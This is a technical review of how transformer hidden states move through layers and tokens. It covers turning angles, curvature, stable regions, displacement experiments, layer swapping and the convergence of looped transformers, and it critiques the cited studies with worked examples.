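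Pandey and colleagues report that hidden states turn by 41 to 48 degrees per layer on reasoning prompts and by 15 to 18 degrees on lexical variants, all far below the 90 degrees of a random walk. Their abstract gives the higher range (0.71–0.83 radians) for reasoning and analogy prompts together, but only reasoning prompts reach it. They suggest that turning angle measures computational complexity and could be used to flag difficult inputs.

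The prompt families also differ in length. The paper reports that all prompts have 5 to 15 tokens, but its examples range from the single word "cat" to an inference of 16 words. Length matters because the paper averages over tokens, but no experiment compares prompts of equal length.

The first token could produce a difference in the same direction as the reported one. Suppose that one coordinate of its hidden state grows by 30 at every layer, as a massive activation might, while every token also takes steps of length 10 in unrelated directions. For a prompt of one token, the turning angle is 26° (0.45 rad). In an average over 15 tokens, the constant drift shrinks 15-fold but the unrelated steps shrink only about fourfold, so the angle rises to 68° (1.19 rad) without any change in how individual tokens move.

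Averaging can also have the opposite effect. If all tokens share a constant step of 5 in addition to their unrelated steps of 10, averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. The angle then falls from 78° for one token to 38° for 15. Which effect is stronger has to be measured in these models and could differ between them.

The control with random weights doesn't rule out either possibility. It reduced the differences between families to less than 0.05 rad, but random weights also remove massive activations and any learned direction that all tokens share. A better test would shuffle the words of each reasoning prompt, which keeps its length and vocabulary but destroys the argument. Following only the last token, or excluding the first token from the average, would isolate the effect of massive activations.

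Length cannot fully explain the differences in turning angle, because the hidden states for single words turn more than those for lexical variants, which are longer on average. Complexity cannot explain that gap either. "Eagle" seems unlikely to require more computation than "a large gray cat", and the examples list "cat" itself in both families. Something other than reasoning evidently changes the turning angle by 0.2 rad or more, about half the gap between reasoning and lexical variants.

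The paper's figures for turning angle and cosine similarity are also hard to reconcile. The total angle a path sweeps through, as seen from the origin, cannot exceed the sum of its turning angles plus 180°. For lexical variants in GPT-2, the 11 turning angles add up to 3.4 rad, so the limit is 6.6 rad. The similarities reported for GPT-2 are 0.35–0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70–0.85 in the middle half and 0.60–0.70 in the last quarter. Even the highest value in each range implies a total sweep of about 8.7 rad. Either the lexical variants have much higher similarities than these, or one set of figures is wrong.

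### Convergence and separation

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states of words for animals, vehicles and emotions group by category. Their convergence index is the mean distance to other categories minus the mean distance within the category, computed after rescaling the states to length one. It was near zero in early layers and peaked at roughly 75 to 85 percent of the depth, reaching 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With randomly assigned categories, the peak was 0.02 to 0.03.

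The random-label control supports the conclusion that the later layers separate these categories, but it gives much weaker support to the paper's description of the groups as attractor basins. The index rises by 0.5 if the distance between groups grows from 0.5 to 1, even if the members of each group don't move closer together. An attractor would also have to draw in states that start elsewhere, and testing for this requires the displacement experiments in the next section.

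For 15 ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", one study compared hidden-state paths in two contexts. The distance between the two paths started near zero and grew about fivefold in each model, with the growth starting at 20 to 25 percent of the depth. If the study tracked the ambiguous word itself, a small starting distance is expected, because the word's embedding is the same in both sentences. Any influence of the context then has to increase the distance.

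The comparison with unambiguous words is therefore essential. For those words, the distance hardly changed (a ratio of 1.1), which is surprising because context normally alters their hidden states too. The caption of the accompanying figure gives a ratio of 6.5 for "mock data", so it is unclear whether the plotted curves are measurements. The separation needs independent replication before anyone relies on its size or timing.

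### Emotional and moral wording

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, kept the prompt almost fixed and changed its tone. The study used 20 sets of prompts, each with a neutral version and moderate and strong versions of positive and negative "concern". One set asks the reader to practise a delivery "repeatedly", "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately". The models were Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b.

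Manson's curvature is a different quantity from the turning angle. With v and a as estimates of the path's velocity and acceleration, it is

κ = √(|a|²|v|² − (a·v)²) / |v|³.

Curvature is the amount of turning per unit of distance, and for a circle of radius r it equals 1/r. Lengths and inner products are computed after multiplying the vectors by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into next-token scores. Manson calls speed measured this way salience. The measure leaves out the final normalisation, so a step that only lengthens the state counts as movement, even though normalisation would keep it from changing the scores.

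The strong positive versions changed LLaMA's curvature more than the moderate ones did, by an average of 0.0085 versus 0.0063 (p = 0.006). They also changed its salience more (p = 0.016). The strong and moderate negative versions did not differ significantly in LLaMA, and Gemma showed no significant differences for either positive or negative versions. Of the eight tests, only the LLaMA curvature result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing, and barely. LLaMA's mean curvature was 0.0743 for neutral prompts and at most 0.0750 for the others.

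Replacing any word in a prompt changes the hidden states from that word onwards. To isolate the effect of tone, a study must therefore compare changes in tone with equally large changes in wording that preserve it. Manson acknowledges that the study lacks controls such as synonym swaps, scrambled prompts and random weights.

Curvature (κ) depends on the scale of the path, which explains at least part of two further findings. Doubling the size of a path doubles its salience and halves its curvature, so the two tend to be negatively correlated when prompts differ in scale. The correlations were −0.89 in LLaMA and −0.56 in Gemma, which Manson interprets as a possible trade-off between distance and reorientation. Gemma's curvature is about 2,000 times smaller than LLaMA's, while the changes in its salience are hundreds of times larger. Much of the difference in curvature between the models is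 therefore probably due to scale, and comparing turning angles would be fairer.

A more secure finding is that low-dimensional plots are poor evidence of whether a path is straight or curved. Manson first compressed the paths to a few dimensions with UMAP, a common visualisation method, and measured their angles there. These angles correlated with those in the full space at only 0.47 for Gemma and −0.25 for LLaMA. LLaMA's compressed paths bent late in the stack, but in the full space their curvature peaks around layer 3.

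### Paths over successive tokens

A second kind of path stays at one layer and follows the text from each token's hidden state to the next. Studies use the same angle formula for both kinds of path, but the results are not interchangeable. If every layer multiplied all hidden states by 1.1, each path over layers would be straight, while the angles along each path over tokens would stay the same as in the embeddings.

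The best-known result about paths over tokens comes from Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023). *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) reports that the 2023 study found curvature near chance level in early layers, with paths straightening with depth and straightest in the middle layers, particularly for predictable text. The proposed explanation is that a model trained to predict the next token benefits from states it can extrapolate along a line.

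For unrelated token vectors, the turning angle expected by chance is 120°, as for independent points. Even a modest shared trend lowers it. Suppose that successive tokens have unrelated vectors of length 1, and that each token's state is also shifted a further distance c in a fixed direction. The cosine of the turning angle is then (c² − 1)/(c² + 2), so the angle is 90° at c = 1 and 60° at c = 2. A model could therefore straighten the path through any text merely by encoding position as a steady drift.

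*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that token paths in Gemma-2-27B were straightest in layers 15 to 25 across 600 passages from LAMBADA, a dataset that requires long-range context. The effect was weaker for random text, which has the same positions but no predictable content. This is evidence that position alone does not explain the straightening.

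For each token, King and colleagues averaged three turning angles from the recent context and used the average to predict the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model is uncertain. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, more sharply bent paths were associated with higher entropy, most clearly around the layers where paths were straightest. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, or roughly 2% of the variance in entropy. In Pythia, the correlation strengthened sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, as paths in the early and middle layers began to straighten.

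*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) measured the paths of hidden states over tokens and over layers as Qwen3-4B processed English stories, and aligned the results to the ends of sentences. The path over tokens was straightest at the last word of a sentence. The path over layers also bent less there, and its length was closer to the straight-line distance between its ends. Both paths returned to their usual shape in the next sentence.

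He and colleagues could predict both curvatures better when they included whether a word ended its sentence, even after accounting for the number of unresolved grammatical relations, the effort of resolving them and how well the word fitted the preceding words. They suggest that the layers transform a word more directly once the sentence is complete. Punctuation may be a simpler explanation, because a sentence-final word comes with a full stop, and punctuation marks can carry massive activations. Repeating the analysis on text without punctuation, or with the largest hidden-state coordinates removed, would distinguish the two explanations.

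## Experiments that displace the hidden state or rearrange layers

Hidden states from many texts follow a similar route through the layers. This could happen because the layers pull the states towards that route, or because they add similar vectors to all of them. To test for a pull, researchers run a text through the model up to layer l, displace the hidden state by a chosen distance in a chosen direction, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the result with the undisturbed run, using the distance or angle between the two states or the change in the next-token probabilities.

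### Returning in distance and returning in angle

Distance and angle can give different results. For example, a displacement might move the state from its undisturbed value of (10, 0) to (10, 2) or, in the last row of the table, to (20, 0).

| What the later layers do | Distance, before → after | Angle, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Add (30, 0) to both states | 2 → 2 | 11.3° → 2.9° |
| Multiply both states by 4 | 2 → 8 | 11.3° → 11.3° |
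| Add (30, 0) to one and (30, −1) to the displaced one | 2 → 1 | 11.3° → 1.4° |
| Add (0, 10) to both, after the displacement to (20, 0) | 10 → 10 | 0° → 18.4° |

In the first row, the displacement does not change the layers' updates, and the angle shrinks only because the states grow. This dilution protects the output because the final normalisation keeps only the direction. The layers remove part of the displacement only in the third row. Shrinking angles are therefore evidence that the layers correct a displacement only if the angles shrink faster than dilution alone would make them.

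The last row shows that length still matters in a model that normalises, because the same added vector turns a longer state less.

### Moving Llama's state across a plane

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts tried a drastic version of the test on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the two directions along which the hidden states of 1,000 passages, pooled across all sublayers, vary most, and laid a grid of typically 10 by 10 points on the plane through them. They then ran the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that" and replaced its hidden state at the input of layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with one of the grid points. They did not use the autoencoder they trained for another part of the paper.

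Paths displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned fairly reliably towards the undisturbed path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 did even worse. Recovery was best in the middle of the stack, although the abstract reports "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers".

The poor result at layer 31 may be due to its being the last layer. Only one recorded state follows its input, so the path had no later layers in which to return. Hidden states at layer 0 have small norms, which may explain the other poor result, since a grid of the same size at every layer would displace them by far more relative to their norms.

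The recovery in the middle layers is also hard to interpret. A grid point specifies two components of the state and sets the other 4,094 to their average, which erases most of what was specific to the prompt. Running the remaining layers from the prompt's own state, projected onto the plane, would show how much of the effect comes from this erasure. If Fernando and Guitchounts replaced only the last token's state, attention could also have restored the lost content from the earlier tokens. Two paths that meet in the plane can still be far apart in the remaining dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or inserting states from other texts instead.

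### Small displacements in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) added small Gaussian noise to hidden states in DINOv2-Giant, an open vision transformer. Hidden states in this model grow steadily with depth, which rules out convergence in distance, so the researchers rescaled every state to length one and compared directions. On average, the displaced path bent back towards the undisturbed one. They interpret this as self-correction, but the same thing would happen if the displacement stayed the same size while the hidden state grew, because it would then change the state's direction less.

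Their second measurement can separate the two explanations. They added noise of the same size at different layers and measured how far the final direction moved. If the layers only diluted the noise, the direction would move equally far wherever the noise was added, because the noise would keep its length and the final state would have the same length each time. If the layers corrected the noise, adding it earlier would move the direction less, because more layers would act on it.

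For the class token, noise had more effect when it was added at later layers, so the earlier layers seem to damp it. For the patch tokens, the effect fell roughly exponentially as the noise was added at later layers. Jacobs and colleagues call this attenuation, but it implies that the layers amplify early noise. Their figure caption describes the opposite trend, a decay with the number of layers remaining, which would be attenuation. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the evidence for self-correction is much better for the class token than for the patch tokens.

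### Stable regions

In language models, the best-documented response to displacement is that the output hardly changes until the state crosses a boundary. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last token's state in a straight line from its value A in one prompt to its value B in another. They did this after the first layer, in 50 steps,

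A + α(B − A),  0 ≤ α ≤ 1,

while the rest of the context stayed that of the first prompt. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final hidden state had moved.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the final state barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again between the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Janiak and colleagues call the parts where it barely moved stable regions. The final state moved at a nearly constant rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which they take as a sign that both states lie in one region.

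They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books, with OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. The jump grew sharper over training and was sharper in larger models. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. When they moved the state after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of after layer 1, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

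Moving the state along a straight line from A to B explains little of this shape. If A and B have equal length and are perpendicular, the state's direction turns fastest at the midpoint, at 1.27 times its average rate, but in the most sensitive pairs the final state moved at more than ten times its average rate.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the pairs they list point to a simpler explanation, at least for states this early in the model. Pairs with a nearly constant rate always had the same last token, even when the excerpts had nothing else in common, while the most sensitive pairs had different last tokens. After one layer, a state probably still reflects mostly its own token, so two occurrences of "the" start out close together. However, "mist" and "dust" are different tokens, so token identity cannot be the whole explanation.

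They also argue that the regions are much larger than the network's linear pieces, the sets of inputs over which no gate changes sign. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of a line that seemed to cross only one boundary. But they compared the gates only at the ends, and most of the gates may have changed sign at the boundary, because the last layer's input probably also stays nearly constant and then jumps. That would leave few linear pieces inside each region.

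### Why a Jacobian misses the boundary

A one-dimensional function with the same shape shows what differentiation leaves out. Let the output be

g(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5))).

As α goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from almost 0 to almost 1, with nearly all of the change between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7. The derivative at α = 0 is 0.0009, so linear extrapolation from there to α = 1 predicts a rise of 0.0009, about 1,100 times too small. At α = 0.5 the derivative is 5, so linear extrapolation to α = 1 predicts a rise of 2.5, five times the actual rise of 0.5.

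The derivative at α = 0 shows that the function is flat there, but doesn't show how far the flat part extends or what lies beyond it. For example, the straight line 0.0009α has almost the same derivative at 0 and never jumps. Finding the boundary requires moving the state a finite distance or computing derivatives along the whole path.

Storm and colleagues found ridges between classes in small image classifiers, along which the largest singular value is high. The boundaries between stable regions resemble these ridges, and the sharp jumps are evidence that language models have similar ridges despite their width.

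### Rotating the state at constant length

Moving in a straight line changes the length of the state as well as its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoided this by rotating the state h through an angle α towards a unit vector u perpendicular to it:

h(α) = cos(α) h + sin(α) |h| u.

The experiments usually rotated the hidden state after layer 2 and measured how far it moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 prompts of five tokens each. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation for which this distance exceeds a threshold.

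They tested whether the model tolerates pushes along some directions better than others. According to one theory, a network that computes with more features than it has dimensions must suppress interference between the features while letting the features themselves through. Its state should then tolerate a push along a mixture of two features better than an equally large push along one of them. They built candidate features from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and fitted an exponent p to the plateau-breaking angles of mixtures. An exponent of 2 means that mixtures have no advantage, and a higher one means that the model tolerates them better.

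The exponent was about 2.3 for these directions across six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 2 for random directions and for the directions of greatest variance. The difference is small in practice. If two directions have the same plateau-breaking angle, then with an exponent of 2.3 an equal mixture of them needs a rotation whose sine is 4.6% larger than for either direction alone.

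With a fixed Jacobian, the squared size of the response is a quadratic function of the displacement. If the effects of two directions partly cancel, their sum has a smaller effect, but the squared response to their difference increases by the same amount. If both the sum and the difference affect a model less than the single directions do, one fixed Jacobian cannot explain the behaviour.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved the input to a group of layers around a full circle passing through a hidden state and measured how fast the group's output changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the output changed slowly at states from real text, and the rate of change peaked about 90 degrees to either side. When a circle passed through two such states, a region of fast change usually separated them.

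They repeated this with synthetic states, including Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The output also changed slowly around these states, but pairs of them generally had no barrier between them. A real pair had a higher barrier than a synthetic pair with a probability of 0.94 to 1.00, depending on the model. Both real and synthetic states therefore lie in regions of low sensitivity, but separation between those regions is characteristic of real text.

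Finlayson and colleagues also tested for error correction. At many layers, synthetic states shrank, while states from real text grew moderately. Shrinking requires an update that points against the state, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. After several more layers, the synthetic states grew at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the synthetic states to more natural regions.

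Dilution could also contribute here. Sarfati and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium moves even random text along much the same route as real text. If the models here do the same, the shared updates gradually outweigh the synthetic starting point. A state that grows at a natural rate may also have joined a different path instead of returning to the one it left. An error-correcting code would have to recover the original message, so a test for error correction would have to displace a real state and check whether it ends near its undisturbed version.

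Crossing a boundary changes what a model writes. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region for refusing a request and another for complying. Pushing a single token's state into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. To switch its output from English to Chinese, they sized each push so that the state landed inside the Chinese region. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than pushes of a fixed size.

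In experiments without context, they kept the marker that opens every text, because a token on its own behaves strangely in some models and can acquire a huge norm, especially in Llama. Fernando and Guitchounts isolated each token, so this supports the concern that their single-layer spectra for early layers partly reflect an unusual input.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Other experiments remove a layer or change the order of the layers instead of displacing the state directly. The skip connection makes both easy, since the state passes unchanged through the gap left by a deleted layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports in an appendix that deleting the first layer badly damaged a language model, while deleting any other single layer barely raised its perplexity. Veit and colleagues had found the same tolerance in residual image networks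 in 2016, but not in networks without skip connections.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured the effect on one million tokens of text. The altered models retained 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, and models with more layers were more robust.

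Lad and colleagues take the mildness of swaps as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Small updates are enough to explain it. Suppose layers 1 and 2 add f₁ and f₂ to the state and have residual Jacobians R₁ and R₂. To first order, deleting layer 1 changes the state after layer 2 by

f₁ + R₂f₁,

while swapping the layers changes it by

R₂f₁ − R₁f₂.

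Swapping two layers keeps both updates and changes only their effects on each other. If each update is a tenth as long as the hidden state, and each changes the other layer's update by a fifth of its own length, then a swap moves the state by at most 4% of its length, while deleting one layer moves it by 8 to 12%. The layers need not commute or resemble each other for this to hold.

The same formulas suggest why early layers are more fragile. The typical singular value of R in Llama's early layers was estimated earlier at about 3.6. If that estimate applies to the updates that layers actually make, each early layer responds to its neighbour's update with a change several times as large, and swapping two early layers would do at least as much damage as deleting one.

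A model that tolerates one swap may still depend on the order of its layers, because reversing a stack of 32 layers takes 496 swaps of neighbours, and their effects can add up. Tolerating a swap also does not show that the layers approximate a smooth flow. In a smooth flow, neighbouring layers apply almost the same function, so the two terms of the swap formula nearly cancel, and the ratio of a swap's effect to a deletion's effect falls as 1/L² with the number of layers L. If the layers are independent and their updates scale as 1/√L, the ratio falls only as 1/√L. Measuring this ratio in the hidden states of models with different depths would help to distinguish the two cases. Lad and colleagues measured the output instead, where a swap can also appear harmless because the altered state stays inside a stable region.

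Damage that looks minor for single tokens can ruin a long answer. If an altered model had an independent 95% chance of matching the original on each token, it would reproduce a 100-token solution only 0.6% of the time. Many changed tokens do no harm, but a calculation tolerates few errors. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that after layer deletion or insertion, accuracy fell to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test. Earlier work had removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with one-token answers.

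### Which layers depend on one another

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used mainly math problems. They ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, skipped a layer, and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its normal size. They kept the largest change over all tokens and problems.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the predicted next token about as much. The late layers therefore seem to add their contributions to the prediction in the residual stream without building on one another. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for earlier tokens, later tokens were almost unaffected if the layer was in the second half, apart from a few layers near the top.

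The size of the updates explains part of this. The updates shrink sharply relative to the hidden state near the middle of the stack and grow again only in the last few layers. Leaving out a small update hardly changes the direction of the hidden state that the next layer receives. The effect on later tokens must also decline with depth in any transformer, because a layer's output can reach other tokens only through the attention sublayers above it. The last layer has none above it, so it cannot affect later tokens. This constraint would produce a gradual decline, so the abrupt change near the middle is probably learned.

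Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that the model uses more of its layers on harder problems. They averaged the layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, over 20 problems at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset and each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions. The average did not rise with difficulty in either dataset. With so few problems, they could have missed a small shift, but the results don't support the idea that the model reserves its later layers for later steps of an argument.

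Another way to rearrange layers is to replace some with copies of others. Jacobs and colleagues did this in the 12-layer DINOv2-Base, which they first divided into blocks of consecutive layers with similar hidden states. When they replaced up to three layers with others from the same block, the model kept far more of its accuracy on ImageNet photographs than when the replacements came from other blocks, which made accuracy collapse. They conclude that layers within a block are interchangeable. But layers in the same block are also closer together, which could also explain the difference. In the three-block division they use elsewhere for this model (layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12), two layers from the same block are on average 2.4 places apart, and two from different blocks 5.5. Replacing layer 7 with layer 6 in one test and with layer 8 in another would hold the distance constant and show whether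 the block boundary itself matters.

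## Looped transformers, where the same layers are repeated

A looped transformer applies the same group of layers several times before it predicts the next token. This adds depth without adding parameters, and users can change the number of passes when they run the model. In many designs, ordinary layers come before the loop (the prelude) and after it (the coda). If h(t) is the array of all tokens' hidden states after t passes and S is the function that the looped group computes, then

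h(t+1) = S(h(t)).

A looped transformer applies the same rule at every step, where a step is a full pass through the repeated group of layers. This makes it an autonomous system, unlike an ordinary stack. Running the loop for hundreds of steps can therefore show whether the hidden state reaches a fixed point, enters a cycle or keeps moving.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four looped language models.

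| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Typical passes in training | Input injection | Normalises the running state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | after each pass |
| Huginn-0125 (3.5B) | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | after every sublayer |
| Retrofitted Llama (1B) | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | no |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | no |

### Why loops need the input again

A fixed point h* satisfies S(h*) = h*. Because the loop repeats the same map S, the eigenvalue test for stability now applies. Small displacements from h* die out if the loop's Jacobian at h* has a spectral radius (largest eigenvalue magnitude) below one, though they can still grow over the first few passes if the Jacobian is non-normal.

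A stable fixed point has a drawback, because the state forgets where it started. The loop h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) goes to 0 for every input. Input injection avoids this by feeding the original input e back in at each pass:

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + e.

The fixed point is now 2e. The loop ends there whether it starts at 8 or −8, but changing e from 1 to 3 moves the fixed point from 2 to 6. In Huginn, the starting state is random noise, and a learned matrix called the adapter combines the current state with the prelude's output before each pass.

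A nonlinear loop without injection can retain a little of its input. For example, the loop h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96, so the result depends only on the sign of the starting value. More generally, *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that, for almost all weights, a smooth loop without injection has only isolated fixed points, at most countably many, and the input can only select one of them.

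Countability alone is a weak restriction, since the set of all possible prompts is also countable. Training is the greater obstacle. At an attracting fixed point, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state shrinks exponentially with the number of passes, so the gradient contains almost no information about how the input should affect the result. In the scalar loop with injection, the derivative with respect to e approaches 2 instead. Labovich also trained single-layer loops on chess, Sudoku and running sums of bits. For the sums, the training strings had 32 bits and the test strings had 512, and every configuration without injection scored 0%.

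### When only the direction settles

Pre-norm loops without injection can also lack a fixed point. In a loop made of one pre-norm sublayer, the update depends only on the direction of each token's vector. At a fixed point the update must be zero in all d coordinates, but a direction has only d − 1 degrees of freedom, so in general no fixed point exists. The direction can still converge while the length grows, for instance if every pass adds the same vector.

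Researchers disagree on whether this counts as convergence. In randomly initialised 12-layer loops, Blayney and colleagues found that no configuration without injection was stable. The pre-norm version seemed to converge by cosine similarity, but they call this an illusion because the hidden state's norm grows without bound. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) concludes that small loops trained with a fixed number of passes do converge. It treats the hidden state's direction as the state, because every sublayer and the output projection receive only the normalised state. In one of its traces, a pass changed the norm by about 9% and the direction by about 4.5 degrees.

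The argument about the sublayers' inputs is sound, but small changes in direction between consecutive passes do not show that the direction settles. If each pass adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the states after passes 100 and 101 have a cosine similarity of 0.995, while those after passes 100 and 400 have a similarity of 0.5. Comparing a state with a much later one is a better test. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* reports that extra passes steadily turn the state towards directions that the output projection never received in training. If so, a loop can converge and still make worse predictions.

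### Cycles inside a pass

Even when a loop converges, the state keeps changing within each pass. Suppose the loop consists of two scalar layers, one that adds 3 and one that divides by 4. The state settles at 4 after the first layer and 1 after the second, so it keeps alternating between the two values. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole group of layers reaches a fixed point, the state after each layer in the group also reaches its own fixed point. As these states stop changing from pass to pass, so does each layer's attention pattern.

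They ran the four models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems and measured the distance from each state to the state after pass 128. This distance is zero at pass 128 by definition, so only an early fall suggests that the state has settled. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

Earlier work on Huginn found tokens whose states circle or drift steadily instead of converging. Blayney and colleagues found this behaviour in only 0.02% of tokens without a system prompt and 0.14% with a long system prompt describing a persona. However, they counted a token as converged if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state in 90% of the passes. This lenient threshold allows an angle of about 18 degrees between the two states, which means many smaller orbits could be counted as fixed points.

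### Lyapunov spectra of Huginn and Ouro

Similarity between states cannot easily distinguish slow convergence from neutral stability or weak chaos. For example, the loop h(t+1) = 0.99h(t) converges, but 28% of a displacement remains after 128 passes. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* (ICML 2026) therefore computes Lyapunov exponents for two of the models. A full spectrum has one exponent for each dimension of the state, and the standard method for computing it is the repeated QR decomposition described earlier, applied to the loop's Jacobians. The paper finds that Huginn-0125 contracts in all dimensions, while Ouro-1.4B is mildly chaotic over the passes measured.

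Huginn's negative Lyapunov exponents are compatible with small stable orbits as well as fixed points, because an attracting cycle in a loop with discrete passes has only negative exponents. For example, h(t+1) = 3.2h(t)(1 − h(t)) ends up alternating between 0.51 and 0.80, with an exponent of −0.92. On a cycle of p passes, the largest exponent is 1/p times the logarithm of the spectral radius of the product of the p Jacobians (*A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification*, 2026). *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) gives the usual reading of a spectrum, in which all exponents are negative at a stable fixed point, a zero exponent indicates a cycle or quasi-periodic motion, and a positive one indicates chaos. The rule for cycles in that reading comes from continuous time.

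A positive Lyapunov exponent does not establish chaos by itself. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) makes this point about a different kind of loop, in which a model's output becomes its next input. For example, the loop h(t+1) = 2h(t) has an exponent of 0.69, but its state only grows without bound. Ouro's normalisation after each pass prevents this by keeping the state bounded.

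### Large terms that nearly cancel

The paper also splits each exponent into contributions from individual sublayers. Stretching factors multiply within a pass, so their logarithms add. If three sublayers stretch a direction by 20, 0.1 and 0.6, they contribute 3.0, −2.3 and −0.5, and the exponent is 0.18. Lowering the last factor from 0.6 to 0.48 would make the sum negative.

Both models show this kind of near-cancellation. In Ouro, compression and expansion are spread over 25 sublayers, probably its 24 layers and the normalisation after each pass. The spectrum is wide because late layers stretch some directions much more than others, while the normalisation shrinks all directions alike. If the coordinates' root mean square reaches 10 by the end of a pass, normalisation with gains of 1 contributes −2.3 to the exponents. In Huginn, the cancellation occurs entirely between the adapter and the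 first block of the loop.

The size of Huginn's opposing terms depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying both the adapter's matrix and the output matrix of the first attention sublayer by 0.1 makes the sum of the state and the attention output ten times smaller. The normalisation that follows cancels this change, so the model computes the same function. Yet the adapter's contribution to every exponent falls by 2.3, and the first block's rises by 2.3. The total is still meaningful, but the paper's conclusion that convergence depends on a balance between these two components needs evidence that such a rescaling would not change. Weakening the injected input in a trained model and recomputing the total would provide some.

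The paper also measured the largest exponent at eight checkpoints of Huginn's training. The contracting regime appeared early and persisted. This suggests that the architecture or its initialisation produces the contraction, though a single training run cannot rule out that the model learned it early in training.

Comparing Huginn with Ouro does not isolate the effect of injection, because the models also differ in normalisation, loop length and number of training passes. Blayney and colleagues varied injection and normalisation separately in models with random weights, using five seeds. Injection produced stable fixed points with most normalisation arrangements, but not with Ouro's. Adding injection to Ouro might therefore not be enough to make it converge.

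### Is Ouro drifting or chaotic?

Both studies find that Ouro does not reach a fixed point, but they describe its motion differently. Blayney and colleagues report a continual drift in which the step between passes keeps shrinking to a low level. In sustained chaos, the steps would not keep shrinking towards zero.

The two results are compatible if the steps level off at a small but nonzero size, or if the state passes slowly by an unstable fixed point. The positive exponent may also come from a transient, as it does for six copies of the matrix A from the first section. Running two slightly different states for several hundred passes would help distinguish these cases. If the dynamics are chaotic, the two states would separate until the distance between them was comparable to the range over which the state moves.

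Ouro's developers trained it with four passes, so its long-run behaviour matters little in normal use. According to *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a set of measurements published on Hugging Face, Ouro's GSM8K score peaks at pass 4 and falls to nearly zero by pass 20, when its answers degenerate into repetition. Chaos could contribute to this decline, but drift into states that the output projection was not trained to decode would be enough to cause it.

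### Recurrent self-attention near the edge

Tomihari and Karakida studied a simpler loop, with a single attention layer and an injected input C:

X(t+1) = RMSNorm(X(t) + η(C + Attn(X(t)))).

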